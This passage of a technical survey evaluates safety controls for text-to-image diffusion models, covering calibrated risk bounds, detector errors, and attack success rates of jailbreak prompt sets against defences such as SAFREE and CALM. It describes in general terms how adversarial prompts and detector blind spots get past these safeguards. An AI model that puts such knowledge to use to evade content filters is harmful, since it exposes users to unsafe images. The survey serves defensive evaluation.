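ProTIP did not measure whether any image was unsafe. If safety labels replaced the CLIP test, the same procedure could bound the share of random misspellings that make a particular prompt produce unsafe images. This bound would be more informative about that prompt than an average over all prompts, but it would not cover an attacker who searches for a misspelling that works.

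### Errors in the labels

A calibrated bound applies to the rate of unsafe images that the labels record. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 prompts lead to unsafe images, and a detector flags the images from 90 of them. If the safety control removes exactly those 90, the detector finds no unsafe images in the calibration set. The rule then supports a limit of about 0.1%, although the other 10 prompts still lead to unsafe images, so the true rate is 1%.

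An operator has to measure the detector's miss rate at the chosen setting, because a rate measured beforehand may no longer hold after correction. In the example, the detector missed 10% of the unsafe images before correction and 100% of those that remained afterward.

False alarms, by contrast, can make a safe guidance setting fail the limit. Schramowski and colleagues estimated a false-alarm rate of roughly 9% for their detectors. At that rate, hardly any setting could meet a 1% limit, even if all its images were safe.

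Human labels are better but expensive. If three people each label one image per prompt for 999 prompts at ten guidance strengths, they make about 30,000 judgements. If the safety control only withholds finished images, they make about 3,000, because the images don't change with the setting.

### Tuning on the calibration data

Calibration works with an adaptive controller as long as the controller is fixed beforehand. The operator can add a single parameter, such as a multiplier on every strength the controller chooses, and calibrate only that parameter.

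The bound fails if the developers have trained the controller on the calibration prompts. In the extreme case, the controller could memorise the 999 prompts and withhold images only for those that would otherwise produce unsafe ones. It would then allow no unsafe images on the calibration set but block none on other prompts. Comparing several controllers on the same calibration set and keeping the best has a similar but milder effect.

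The remedy is to collect fresh prompts after all design decisions, or to set some aside at the start. Yang and Wang used about 30% of their calibration pictures for tuning and 70% for the certificate. Such a split can leave too little data for the certificate. On a second dataset, it left only 13 pictures with defects, so even with no failures the upper bound would have been 20.6%, above their limit of 15%.

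### When users send different prompts

Exchangeability also fails when the prompts change. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If all the cases are independent draws, the average risk is at most α + d. For example, if attack prompts replace 5% of ordinary requests, a limit of 1% becomes 6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound that adds up the distances for all n calibration cases. With 999 cases, that bound is already uninformative when d is 0.1%.

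For the requests of someone who sends only attack prompts, d is close to 1 and the bound offers no protection.

A calibrated bound can fail without any attacker if the subject matter changes. When Yang and Wang tested their system on defect types kept out of training and calibration, the detector missed the defect in 81% to 90% of cases, compared with their limit of 15% for familiar types. Kang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that new kinds of requests or attacks may invalidate their certificates.

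If the operator knows how the prompts have changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that reweighting can restore the bound. Each calibration case gets a weight w that states how much more common its prompt is now than before. The condition for a new prompt x becomes

(sum of the weights of unsafe cases + w(x)) / (sum of all weights + w(x)) ≤ α

This works well for modest changes. But suppose a new prompt is 50 times as common as before, while the 999 calibration prompts each have a weight of 1. Even if none of the calibration prompts is unsafe, the left side is 50/1,049, or 4.8%. No ordinary setting meets a 1% limit, so the system uses its most cautious one. If prompts of a new kind could not have occurred in the calibration data, they have no finite weight. The proof also assumes that the weights are known, but in practice operators have to estimate them.

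Operators can prepare for a specified class of attacks by counting a calibration prompt as unsafe if any variant in the class produces an unsafe image. The bound then holds even if an attacker picks the worst variant of each new prompt. The number of images needed grows quickly with the number of letters changed. A 50-letter prompt has 1,250 variants with one wrong letter, so checking them all for 999 such prompts takes about 1.2 million images at each setting. With two wrong letters, each prompt has more than 765,000 variants. The bound does not cover attacks outside the class, such as a complete rewording.

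The remaining option is to recalibrate regularly with recent prompts. Each round requires new labels, and an attack that appears between rounds can keep working until the next one. Recalibration also cannot make an adaptive attacker's prompts exchangeable with the calibration data, because the attacker writes them after seeing how the system responds at its new setting.

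## Benchmark experiments on adaptive safety control

Most papers on adaptive safety control measure safety with a benchmark instead of a calibrated bound. Researchers generate images from a fixed list of harmful prompts, with and without the safety control, and compare the rates of unsafe images. They also generate images from harmless captions to see how much the control reduces image quality.

### The usual experiment

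*Decoupled Safety Control* describes a typical set-up. The base model is Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. The harmful prompts all aim to produce nudity. Of these, 79 come from Ring-A-Bell, 116 from UnlearnDiff and 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts avoid explicit words. An attack succeeds if NudeNet gives the image a nudity probability above 0.6, and the attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed.

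Quality tests use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For 10,000 of these captions, *Decoupled Safety Control* reports FID and the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption.

Studies that cover several kinds of harm usually add I2P, a set of user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues used to test Safe Latent Diffusion. They also need a broader detector, such as Q16, which classifies many kinds of inappropriate images.

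Researchers use transferred attacks, reusing unchanged prompts that were built to defeat some other system. The shorter prompt lists also give coarse results. With 79 prompts and one image for each, a single image changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

Researchers usually compare new methods with Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE (Yoon et al., 2024). SAFREE corrects the encoded prompt instead of the predicted noise. It encodes a list of harmful terms and finds the subspace that these encodings span, called the "toxic subspace". If a prompt lies close to this subspace, SAFREE removes the part of the prompt's encoding that falls inside it. For example, if encodings had two numbers instead of several hundred and the harmful direction were (1, 0), a prompt encoded as (3, 4) would become (0, 4). This also removes any harmless meaning encoded along the same direction.

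### Strength that follows the prompt or the image

Yu and Moon's SP-Guard estimates danger in the first ten steps and uses that estimate to set the strength of its correction. The estimate is the average cosine similarity between the prompt's direction and the direction of the closest unsafe concept (1 when the two directions coincide, 0 when they are unrelated).

The comparison with the Strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion is the most informative, because the two methods are about equally safe on I2P. The unsafe rates are averages over four detectors.

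| Setting | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 25.2% | 78.5% | 67.3% | 27.2% | 19.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 11.6% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 15.5% | 25.8 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 48.6% | 15.1% | 20.8 |

SP-Guard is safer on every set, though only slightly on some, and it raises FID by 1.4 instead of 6.4. This is good evidence of a better trade-off between safety and quality. The results don't show how much of the gain comes from adapting the strength to the prompt, because SP-Guard also corrects different parts of the latent grid, and Yu and Moon did not test the two changes separately.

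SP-Guard fixes its estimate after ten steps, although unsafe content can emerge later. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, recalculate the danger at every step. Their score compares two squared distances between noise predictions:

presence = ‖ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ)‖² − ‖ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, u)‖²

As before, c is the prompt and u is the text describing what should not appear. The score is positive when the prompted prediction is closer to the unsafe prediction than to the unprompted one. If the score exceeds a limit, the software makes the smallest change to the prediction that brings the score back to the limit.

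Suppose the unprompted prediction for one number is 0.10, the prompted one 0.30 and the unsafe one 0.25. The score is 0.20² − 0.05², or 0.0375. With a limit of zero, the correction lowers 0.30 to 0.175, halfway between the unprompted and unsafe predictions. If the unsafe prediction were −0.05, the score would be negative and the software would change nothing. The full method also uses the scores from earlier steps, and it multiplies the correction by a constant above 1 because Choi and colleagues found that this made removal more reliable.

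An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, scales the correction by p / (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the image contains the unwanted concept. The exact formula behind Safe Denoiser has the same form. Choi and colleagues object that this ratio is extremely sensitive when p is close to 1. If the estimate rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the strength roughly doubles, from 49 to 99. Their own correction grows in proportion to how far the score exceeds the limit.

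Choi and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four families of attack prompts, including the three described above. They report lower attack success rates and preserved quality on harmless captions. In the abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website, titled *Inference Time Concept Removal Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, they make the stronger claim that quality improves. The limit guarantees little about the pictures because it applies to the model's estimate of whether the concept is present.

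### When suppressing one harm increases another

Xiang and colleagues tested what happens when the text u names only some of the seven categories of harm. They took 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones from T2VSafetyBench, a collection originally meant for video generators. The rates below are for the sexual prompts, with NudeNet as the detector.

| What the correction steers away from | Safe Latent Diffusion, SD 1.5 | SAFREE, SD 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
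|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 32.6% | 7.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 72.6% | 50.2% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 68.8% | 40.4% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 67.6% | 43.8% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 41.0% | 13.2% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% |

Steering away from hate made sexual images more common on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Xiang and colleagues call such effects harmful conflicts and explain them by the angles between directions. Suppose the sexual direction is (1, 0) and the hate direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the hate direction adds 0.6 along the sexual direction. Subtracting the average of the two, (0.2, 0.4), corrects for sexual content only a fifth as strongly as subtracting the sexual direction alone.

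The evidence for weakening is much stronger than the evidence for an outright increase. With Safe Latent Diffusion on the older model, adding the other six categories raised the rate from 3.2% to 48.8% (from 16 to 244 of 500 images). On Stable Diffusion 3, the rate rose less but still more than doubled. By contrast, steering away from hate added only 26 images out of 500. With a longer and more detailed list of hate terms, it added one image, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly.

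The conflict also did not appear with violent prompts. Q16 flagged 52.8% of their images without correction. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this most, to 6.2%, when it steered away from violence itself. Steering away from a mismatched category also lowered the rate in every case, to 34.6% for hate, 26.4% for sexual content and 18.6% for illegal activity.

Xiang and colleagues' remedy is to pick one category at each step. The software calculates a separate unsafe direction for each of the seven categories, finds the one most similar to the prompt's direction, and applies the usual correction for that category alone. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it.

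| Prompt set | Prompts | No defence | Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | With category selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 42.2% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 3,443 | 58.3% | 25.2% | 9.8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 904 | 52.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| CoProV2 | 1,000 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Quality on harmless captions was almost the same as with the Max preset, but the time per image rose from 4 seconds to about 10 because the denoising network has to make a prediction for every category.

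The largest gain from category selection, 15.4 points on T2VSafetyBench, depends heavily on the wording of the list of harmful terms. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the terms with synonyms, ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion improved from 25.2% to 14.8%, which is about two-thirds of the gain that selection had produced with the original list. Selection still helped with all four lists they tried, by between 4 and 15 points.

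Xiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify each prompt once, before generation. This worked nearly as well on T2VSafetyBench (12.3%), but on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts it was worse than no selection (20.1% against 15.7%). They attribute this to ambiguous prompts and to the category staying fixed while the image develops.

### Do unsafe meanings share a direction?

A broader description of "unsafe" may not solve the problem if the categories conflict. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) studied this using the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had a language model write 30 unsafe terms for each of the seven categories and examined how the encodings of these 210 terms are arranged.

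One measure was effective rank, which indicates roughly how many independent directions a set of encodings needs. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation along each direction, it equals

exp(−Σ rⱼ · log rⱼ)

A set that varies along one direction scores 1, and one that varies equally along ten directions scores 10. The terms for a single category scored around 22, and all seven categories together scored about 187. Park and colleagues conclude that unsafe meanings are spread across many directions, so a method like SAFREE would have to remove a great many to cover them.

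These numbers are less striking than they look. Park and colleagues subtracted the average encoding first, so 30 encodings can span at most 29 directions, and 210 can span at most 209. A list of unrelated harmless words might also score close to the maximum, but Park and colleagues give no effective rank for such a list.

They do give a comparison for another measure, the overlap between the main directions of two categories, which is 1 when the directions coincide. The average overlap was 0.028 for pairs of unsafe categories, 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories, and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds, which are related. By this measure, unsafe categories such as hate and nudity have little more in common than unrelated harmless topics do.

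However, this test also subtracted each category's average, so it could not detect a direction that all the averages share. Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that a useful direction exists. They trained a linear classifier, which scores terms along a single direction, to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones. It recognised 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen in training.

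A direction can distinguish unsafe terms from harmless ones without containing most of the unsafe terms' meaning. Suppose three unsafe terms have the encodings (1, 5, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 5), and harmless terms have 0 in the first position. The first number identifies every unsafe term, but setting it to zero leaves each one almost unchanged. This would also fit the finding in *No Safe Dose* that removing the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts did not lower the unsafe rate.

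Removing more directions does more damage to harmless meanings close to the unsafe ones. The same classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms but 27.0% of harmless terms on related subjects, such as combat sports, surgery, military history and butchery. When Park and colleagues removed the unsafe subspace, these related terms also lost more of their similarity to their original meaning than the general ones did. They call this the coverage–selectivity trade-off, because a subspace small enough to spare the related terms misses many unsafe meanings.

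The task is difficult partly because isolated words are ambiguous. "Bleeding" and "skinning" appear in Park and colleagues' lists of both unsafe and permitted terms, so no classifier could label them correctly in both places. Two words out of 150 are too few to explain the 27% rate, but they show why context matters. The experiment measured encoded terms, not pictures, so the result does not imply that a safety control would spoil 27% of images on these subjects.

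### Correcting towards a harmless counterpart

Park and colleagues' method, CALM, pairs each unsafe term with a harmless one, such as "shooting" with "photography" and "beating" with "drumming". It checks which term in each pair the prompt is more similar to and combines the results into a score for each category. For up to three categories with positive scores, it moves the encoding of each affected token just far enough to cross to the harmless side and corrects the noise predictions during the first 30% of the steps. If no category has a positive score, it makes no correction.

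Compared with no defence, adaptive safety control lowered the attack success rate from 79.7% to 7.6% on Ring-A-Bell, from 96.2% to 18.2% on MMA-Diffusion, and from 80.2% to 17.6% on UnlearnDiff. FID rose only from 24.5 to 24.7. On 379 I2P prompts, the average rate across seven kinds of harm, as judged by a vision-language model, fell from 37.8% to 15.9%.

CALM also worked on newer generators, though less well on FLUX.1 than on OmniGen2. The attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 73.4% to 43.0% for FLUX.1 and from 62.0% to 19.0% for OmniGen2. The choice of word pairs seems to matter less than one might expect. When Park and colleagues had two other language models write new lists, the rate for MMA-Diffusion was 12.2% with one and 21.3% with the other.

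To find out which parts of CALM made it safer, the researchers ran smaller tests with three random draws of 30 attack prompts each. On average, 45.6% of attacks succeeded when the software removed a single pooled subspace, against 6.7% with the full method, which supports the move away from one global target. Limiting the software to three categories had no measurable effect on safety, since the rate was also 6.7% when it could act on all seven. The limit slightly improved the match between picture and prompt, but with so few prompts that difference could be due to chance.

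Park and colleagues also tested Xiang and colleagues' category selection on Ring-A-Bell. It reduced the attack's success rate from 64.6% to 48.1% when added to Safe Latent Diffusion. When added to SAFREE, it raised the rate from 27.8% to 72.2%, nearly as high as with no defence. Xiang and colleagues had found small improvements with SAFREE on all four of their prompt sets. The garbled attack prompts may lead the software to select the wrong category, so that SAFREE leaves the sexual content in place, but neither paper tested this.

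### Deciding at each step whether to intervene

*Decoupled Safety Control* adds a controller to an existing method. At each step, the software estimates how strongly the current predictions point towards unsafe content and how much a correction would interfere with the rest of the prompt. It then applies a full additional correction, applies one without the part that would interfere, or leaves the existing method to act alone. The additional correction fades after 72% of the steps.

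| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 |
| The same with the controller | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
| The same with the controller | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 |

The researchers chose the controller's settings on data separate from the benchmarks and kept them fixed throughout. On Stable Diffusion 3, adding the controller to SAFREE reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks from 27.8% to 3.8%. On CoPro, a broader set of prompts covering seven categories of harm, the average unsafe rate fell from 15.3% with SAFREE alone to 8.8% with the controller added.

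The gain depends on several parts of the controller working together. When the researchers replaced one part at a time with SAFREE's default behaviour, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion was 39% to 49%, against 16.7% for the complete controller. Replacing the rules for the strength and timing of the correction raised the rate most.

Timing also mattered in *Not All Steps Matter* (2026), which removes a concept by weakening certain directions inside the denoising network. Varying both the strength and the choice of directions across denoising steps removed concepts more thoroughly than a uniform intervention and recovered most of the quality the uniform version lost.

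### Which results can stand side by side

A comparison across papers is fair only if the model, the prompts and the detector match. The experiments on CALM and *Decoupled Safety Control* come closest to meeting this condition. Both use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and NudeNet, and their results on Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are almost identical for the undefended model and for SAFREE.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
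|---|---|---|
| CALM | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with the controller | 8.9% | 16.9% |
| SAFREE with the controller | 2.5% | 16.7% |

These results do not show which method is best. On Ring-A-Bell, CALM and SAFREE with the controller differ by only four images, and on MMA-Diffusion all three rates are within two percentage points. The table omits UnlearnDiff because the papers report different rates for SAFREE itself on it (28.4% and 35.3%).

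The other methods can't be added to this comparison because they were tested differently. Yu and Moon average the results of four detectors, including NudeNet. Xiang and colleagues use a different version of Stable Diffusion and mostly different prompts. Choi and colleagues use three versions of the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

Ignoring such differences can lead to serious mistakes, as results for Safe Latent Diffusion show. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also tested it on Ring-A-Bell. Their result, and those from four other papers, all carry the name of the same method and the same attack:

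| Test by | No defence | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Moon, Max preset | 78.5% | 33.8% |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 79.7% | 48.1% |
| Park and colleagues | 79.7% | 64.6% |
| Meng and colleagues, nudity prompts | 81% | 82% |
| Yousaf and colleagues | 98.1% | 98.1% |

Safe Latent Diffusion blocks more than half of the successful attacks in some papers and none in others. Differences in presets, prompt selection and detectors probably all contribute. A new method that scores 30% on "Ring-A-Bell" could therefore be only slightly or far better than Safe Latent Diffusion, so readers need the baseline from the same experiment.

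### Losses that the usual quality scores hide

FID does not measure whether a picture matches its prompt, so a model can score well even if its pictures get the details wrong. If the prompt were "three golden retrievers", a picture of two lifelike dogs would barely worsen the score. Yousaf and colleagues therefore used TIFA, a test with about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions about objects, colours, numbers and positions. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated pictures, and the TIFA score is the percentage of correct answers.

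| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| MACE | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 |

DES retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards a safe target, and MACE erases concepts from the model's weights. DES slightly improved the model's FID, but the model produced fewer correct images, and its score for prompts about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. DES ranks above Safe Latent Diffusion on FID but below it on TIFA.

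Yousaf and colleagues argue that the CLIP score also hides the losses, but their results only partly support this. The CLIP score reflects the damage, ranking the nine defended models they tested in the same order as TIFA apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. However, a drop from 26.5 to 23.8 looks minor to a reader who does not know that it can accompany an 18% loss on TIFA.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the losses to the text encoder. After safety training, encodings of harmless prompts lie closer together, and many prompts have different nearest neighbours than before. For DES, question categories with fewer preserved neighbours tended to have greater losses (correlation −0.90). When they added penalties for both kinds of change to DES's training, the TIFA score recovered to 75.4, while the average attack success rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. This suggests that much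 of the loss was avoidable.

Most of the models tested were retrained or edited, and none of the five adaptive methods was among them. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the text encoder unchanged, and its TIFA score fell by only 3.1%. On GenEval, a second test of whether pictures match their prompts, its average over four tasks fell by only 3.9%, partly because counting improved. However, its share of correct pictures for prompts with two objects fell from 34.9% to 25.8%.

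Adaptive methods could have similar weaknesses. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, SAFREE with the controller has a better FID than the undefended model, but its CLIP score is a point lower (30.4 against 31.4). Safe Latent Diffusion with the controller has a CLIP score of 28.7, though most of that loss was already present without the controller. For CALM, the drop is 0.3 points. These drops can't be converted into TIFA losses, because the papers use different captions and may use different versions of CLIP. Running TIFA on the adaptive methods would show whether they have these weaknesses.

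COCO captions are also a weak test of whether a controller interferes with harmless requests. They describe scenes such as giraffes in grass or a car parked at a house, which a controller that reacts only to signs of danger will rarely alter. Mistakes are more likely with requests for a wrestling match or a surgical training picture, subjects on which Park and colleagues' classifier raised many false alarms. Park and colleagues show examples in which CALM preserves the requested content for such prompts, but they do not report how often it fails.

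### From a benchmark to a claim about safety

The experiments are good evidence that adaptive control often improves the trade-off between safety and quality on the prompts tested. SP-Guard achieved a better trade-off than a preset with similar safety on I2P, and adding the controller from *Decoupled Safety Control* to either older method improved both safety and FID.

The unsafe rates, such as 2.5% on Ring-A-Bell, do not estimate how often a service would produce an unsafe image, because the attack prompts were not a random sample of users' requests. A low rate can also mean that an old attack works poorly against the new defence because it was designed to get past something else.

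## What a measured rate of unsafe images can establish

To interpret a measured unsafe rate, a reader needs to know how often the labels are wrong and how many independent tests the rate is based on, but results tables usually omit both.

### How well detectors agree with people

Chen, Chen and colleagues compared several detectors with human judgement in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). They generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, mostly from prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. Three experts labelled each image for nudity, violence and horror. By majority vote, 42% of the images showed at least one of these types of content.

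The detectors' results for horror differed widely. VQA is a vision-language model that answers a yes-or-no question about the picture. CLIP selects the best-fitting of four short descriptions, and MHSC is a small classifier trained on CLIP's image features. The false-alarm rates in the last column are calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| Detector | Agreement with experts | Horror images found | Harmless images flagged |
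|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 89.3% | 94.8% | 13% |
| CLIP | 74.6% | 48.2% | 15% |
| MHSC | 73.6% | 16.0% | 3% |

These figures imply that about 29% of the images counted as horror, but the paper's summary of its labels gives 21.5%. The comparison probably used a different selection of images or a looser definition.

MHSC missed five out of six horror images, so a generator could look safe by this detector and still produce many horror images. A high rate of agreement with experts can hide such misses when most images are harmless. In a companion paper, *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), CLIP agreed with the experts about violence on 90.7% of images but found only 35% of the violent ones. Only 11% of the images were violent, so a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the experts about 89% of the time.

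NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, agreed with the experts on 81.8% of images. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) notes that NudeNet's developers had reported 94.7% on 2,000 images of their own. Some detectors also do worse on generated images than on photographs. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested eight detectors on labelled images from the web and from an image generator, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both misses and false alarms. NudeNet scored 0.65 on web images and 0.60 on generated ones. For violence, Q16 scored 0.69 on web images and 0.61 on generated ones.

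*UnsafeBench* traces part of this drop to artistic styles. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to turn unsafe photographs into oil paintings. As the style grew stronger, NudeNet, Q16 and a third detector generally missed more of the unsafe images. A common rule counts an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it. This rule scored 0.67 on the categories the two detectors cover.

Two papers can also use the same detector but count different things. Na and colleagues count an image as nude if NudeNet finds any of four exposed body parts: female breasts, female or male genitals, or the anus. *SHIFT* (2026) uses nine, including feet, armpits and the belly, when it measures inappropriate images. A picture of someone barefoot on a beach could therefore count as inappropriate in *SHIFT* but safe in Na and colleagues' tests.

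### Ruined images that count as safe

A safety control can lower the unsafe rate by damaging images so badly that a detector no longer recognises a person in them. *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which strong guidance turned the image into noise and NudeNet labelled it safe. The usual quality tests don't detect this damage because they use harmless captions, and it occurs on hostile prompts.

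Kil and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, sort images from hostile prompts into four groups: safe, partly nude, fully nude, and not relevant to the prompt. The last group includes ruined pictures. They tested several methods, including RECE, which erases concepts by editing the generator's weights, and their own method, ASCG. ASCG is a form of adaptive safety control that uses a classifier to decide at which steps and in which parts of the latent grid to intervene. These are the results for the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts:

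| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Fully nude | Partly nude | Safe | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.4% | 74.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% | 3.8% |
| RECE | 11.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 51.9% | 45.6% |
| SAFREE | 8.9% | 12.7% | 19.0% | 58.2% | 10.1% |
| ASCG | 69.6% | 8.9% | 44.3% | 39.2% | 7.6% |

RECE is one of the best methods when measured with NudeNet, but nearly half of its pictures had nothing to do with the prompt. ASCG gives no improvement when measured with NudeNet, but measurements with Qwen3-VL show that it removes most full nudity.

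Kil and colleagues attribute the disagreement to NudeNet's tendency to flag swimwear and sports clothes. This can't be the whole explanation, because NudeNet flagged fewer of the images generated with SAFREE than Qwen3-VL classified as fully nude. The result also depends on whether partial nudity counts as unsafe. ASCG lowers the rate from 74.7% to 8.9% if only full nudity counts. If partial nudity counts too, ASCG lowers the rate from 84.8% to 53.2%, and SAFREE lowers it further, to 31.7%. Kil and colleagues argue that Qwen3-VL is closer to human judgement, but they support this with examples rather than a comparison against human labels.

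Damage to a model can also raise its measured rate. In the experiments for *No Safe Dose*, a model trained for too long on a small set of pictures produced visual artefacts that the detector flagged as unsafe. Models at a very early stage of training produced only noise, which the same detector never flagged. The researchers left both sets of results out of their comparisons. A paper that keeps such images should report how many there are.

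### Scoring with the detector that steers

Na and colleagues' method, STG, changes the encoded prompt to lower NudeNet's scores, and their main test for nudity also uses NudeNet. STG could therefore do well on this test either by removing nudity or by producing nudity that NudeNet does not recognise, and NudeNet's count cannot distinguish between the two.

Na and colleagues acknowledged the problem and rescored the images with a separate classifier from Falcons.ai. The two detectors sometimes disagreed, but STG still blocked more nudity than other methods that changed the images by a similar amount. Its advantage therefore probably does not come only from exploiting NudeNet's mistakes.

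STG used CLIP to steer images away from violence. GPT-4o then scored the images, and Q16 served as a second check. This check is not fully independent of the steering because Q16 is also built on CLIP, so it may miss the same images as the steering model. Na and colleagues found a correlation of 0.943 between the safety scores from GPT-4o and Q16 across models and settings. This supports the ranking of the methods but not the rates themselves, because the correlation would be perfect even if Q16 always flagged exactly half as many images as GPT-4o.

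### Correcting an observed rate

If someone has measured a detector's errors, a simple formula can correct for them. Let p be the true unsafe rate, m the share of unsafe images that the detector misses, and f the share of safe images that it flags. The detector then flags

observed = p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f

and solving for p gives

p = (observed − f) / (1 − m − f)

In *UnsafeBench*, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and flagged 16.6% of harmless ones as hateful. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, missed 14.4% and flagged 42.5%. If Q16 flags 20% of a generator's images as hateful, the rate corrected for these errors is (0.200 − 0.166) / (1 − 0.306 − 0.166), or 6.4%. GPT-4V would flag about 45% of the same images, so both uncorrected rates greatly overstate the share that is hateful.

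The correction works only if the error rates apply to the images being tested. If Q16 flagged 15% of them, the formula would give an impossible rate of −3%, which would suggest that Q16 raises fewer false alarms on these images than on those in *UnsafeBench*. Confirming a very low unsafe rate also requires precise error rates. To show that a rate is around 0.1% with a detector that flags about 5% of safe images, a tester would need to know the 5% to within about 0.1 percentage points, which takes roughly 180,000 images known to be safe.

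Detectors' error rates can differ greatly between collections of images. *No Safe Dose* applied four detectors to its training pictures and to the output of a generator trained on a filtered version of them:

| Detector | Training pictures flagged | Generated images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 16.6% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 2.4% | 9.2% |

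LlamaGuard 3 flagged by far the largest share of the training pictures but tied for the smallest share of the generated images, so no constant factor could convert its rates into another detector's. The detectors agreed much more on comparisons between models. All four found more unsafe images when the training data included unsafe pictures, and the fewest with a text encoder trained for safety.

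### How many tests a bound needs

Even with perfect labels, a test that finds no unsafe images does not show that the rate is zero. If each test fails with probability p, n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
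| 95 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | One in a million |

Na and colleagues' nudity test has 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts. If those prompts were a random sample from a larger population, a result of zero unsafe images would still be consistent with an unsafe-image rate of 3.1% in that population.

When there are failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in n tests would have a probability of 5%. For SAFREE with the controller from *Decoupled Safety Control*, the 2.5% rate on Ring-A-Bell corresponds to two successful attacks out of 79, which gives an upper bound of 7.8%.

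*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to repeated answers from a language model to a single prompt. It calculates a lower and an upper bound together and allows half of the error probability for each. The numbers above use all 5% for the upper bound, because a safety claim needs only that one. In one of the paper's examples, the interval jumps whenever a harmful answer appears. A tester who stops sampling as soon as the bound looks good will therefore pass too many unsafe systems, so the tester has to fix the number of tests in advance.

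### Several images from one prompt

The binomial bound assumes independent tests, but several images from the same prompt are not independent tests of the average risk, because a prompt that has produced one unsafe image is more likely than other prompts to produce another.

*No Safe Dose* reports an unsafe rate of 15.6%, plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, from an experiment with 256 prompts and 16 images per prompt. That margin would be correct for 4,096 independent images, but 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, so images from the same prompt are not independent. If each prompt counts as one observation, the margin is at least 2.5 points. The 4,096 images therefore provide no more information about the average risk than about 800 images, each from a different prompt.

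The loss is greater when a test has fewer prompts and more images per prompt. One of Meng and colleagues' nudity tests used 50 prompts with 20 images each. With the same degree of clustering, those 1,000 images would be worth about 170 independent ones. In the worst case, where each prompt produces either only unsafe images or none, they would be worth only 50. If the test then found no unsafe images, the upper bound on the unsafe rate would be 5.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent images.

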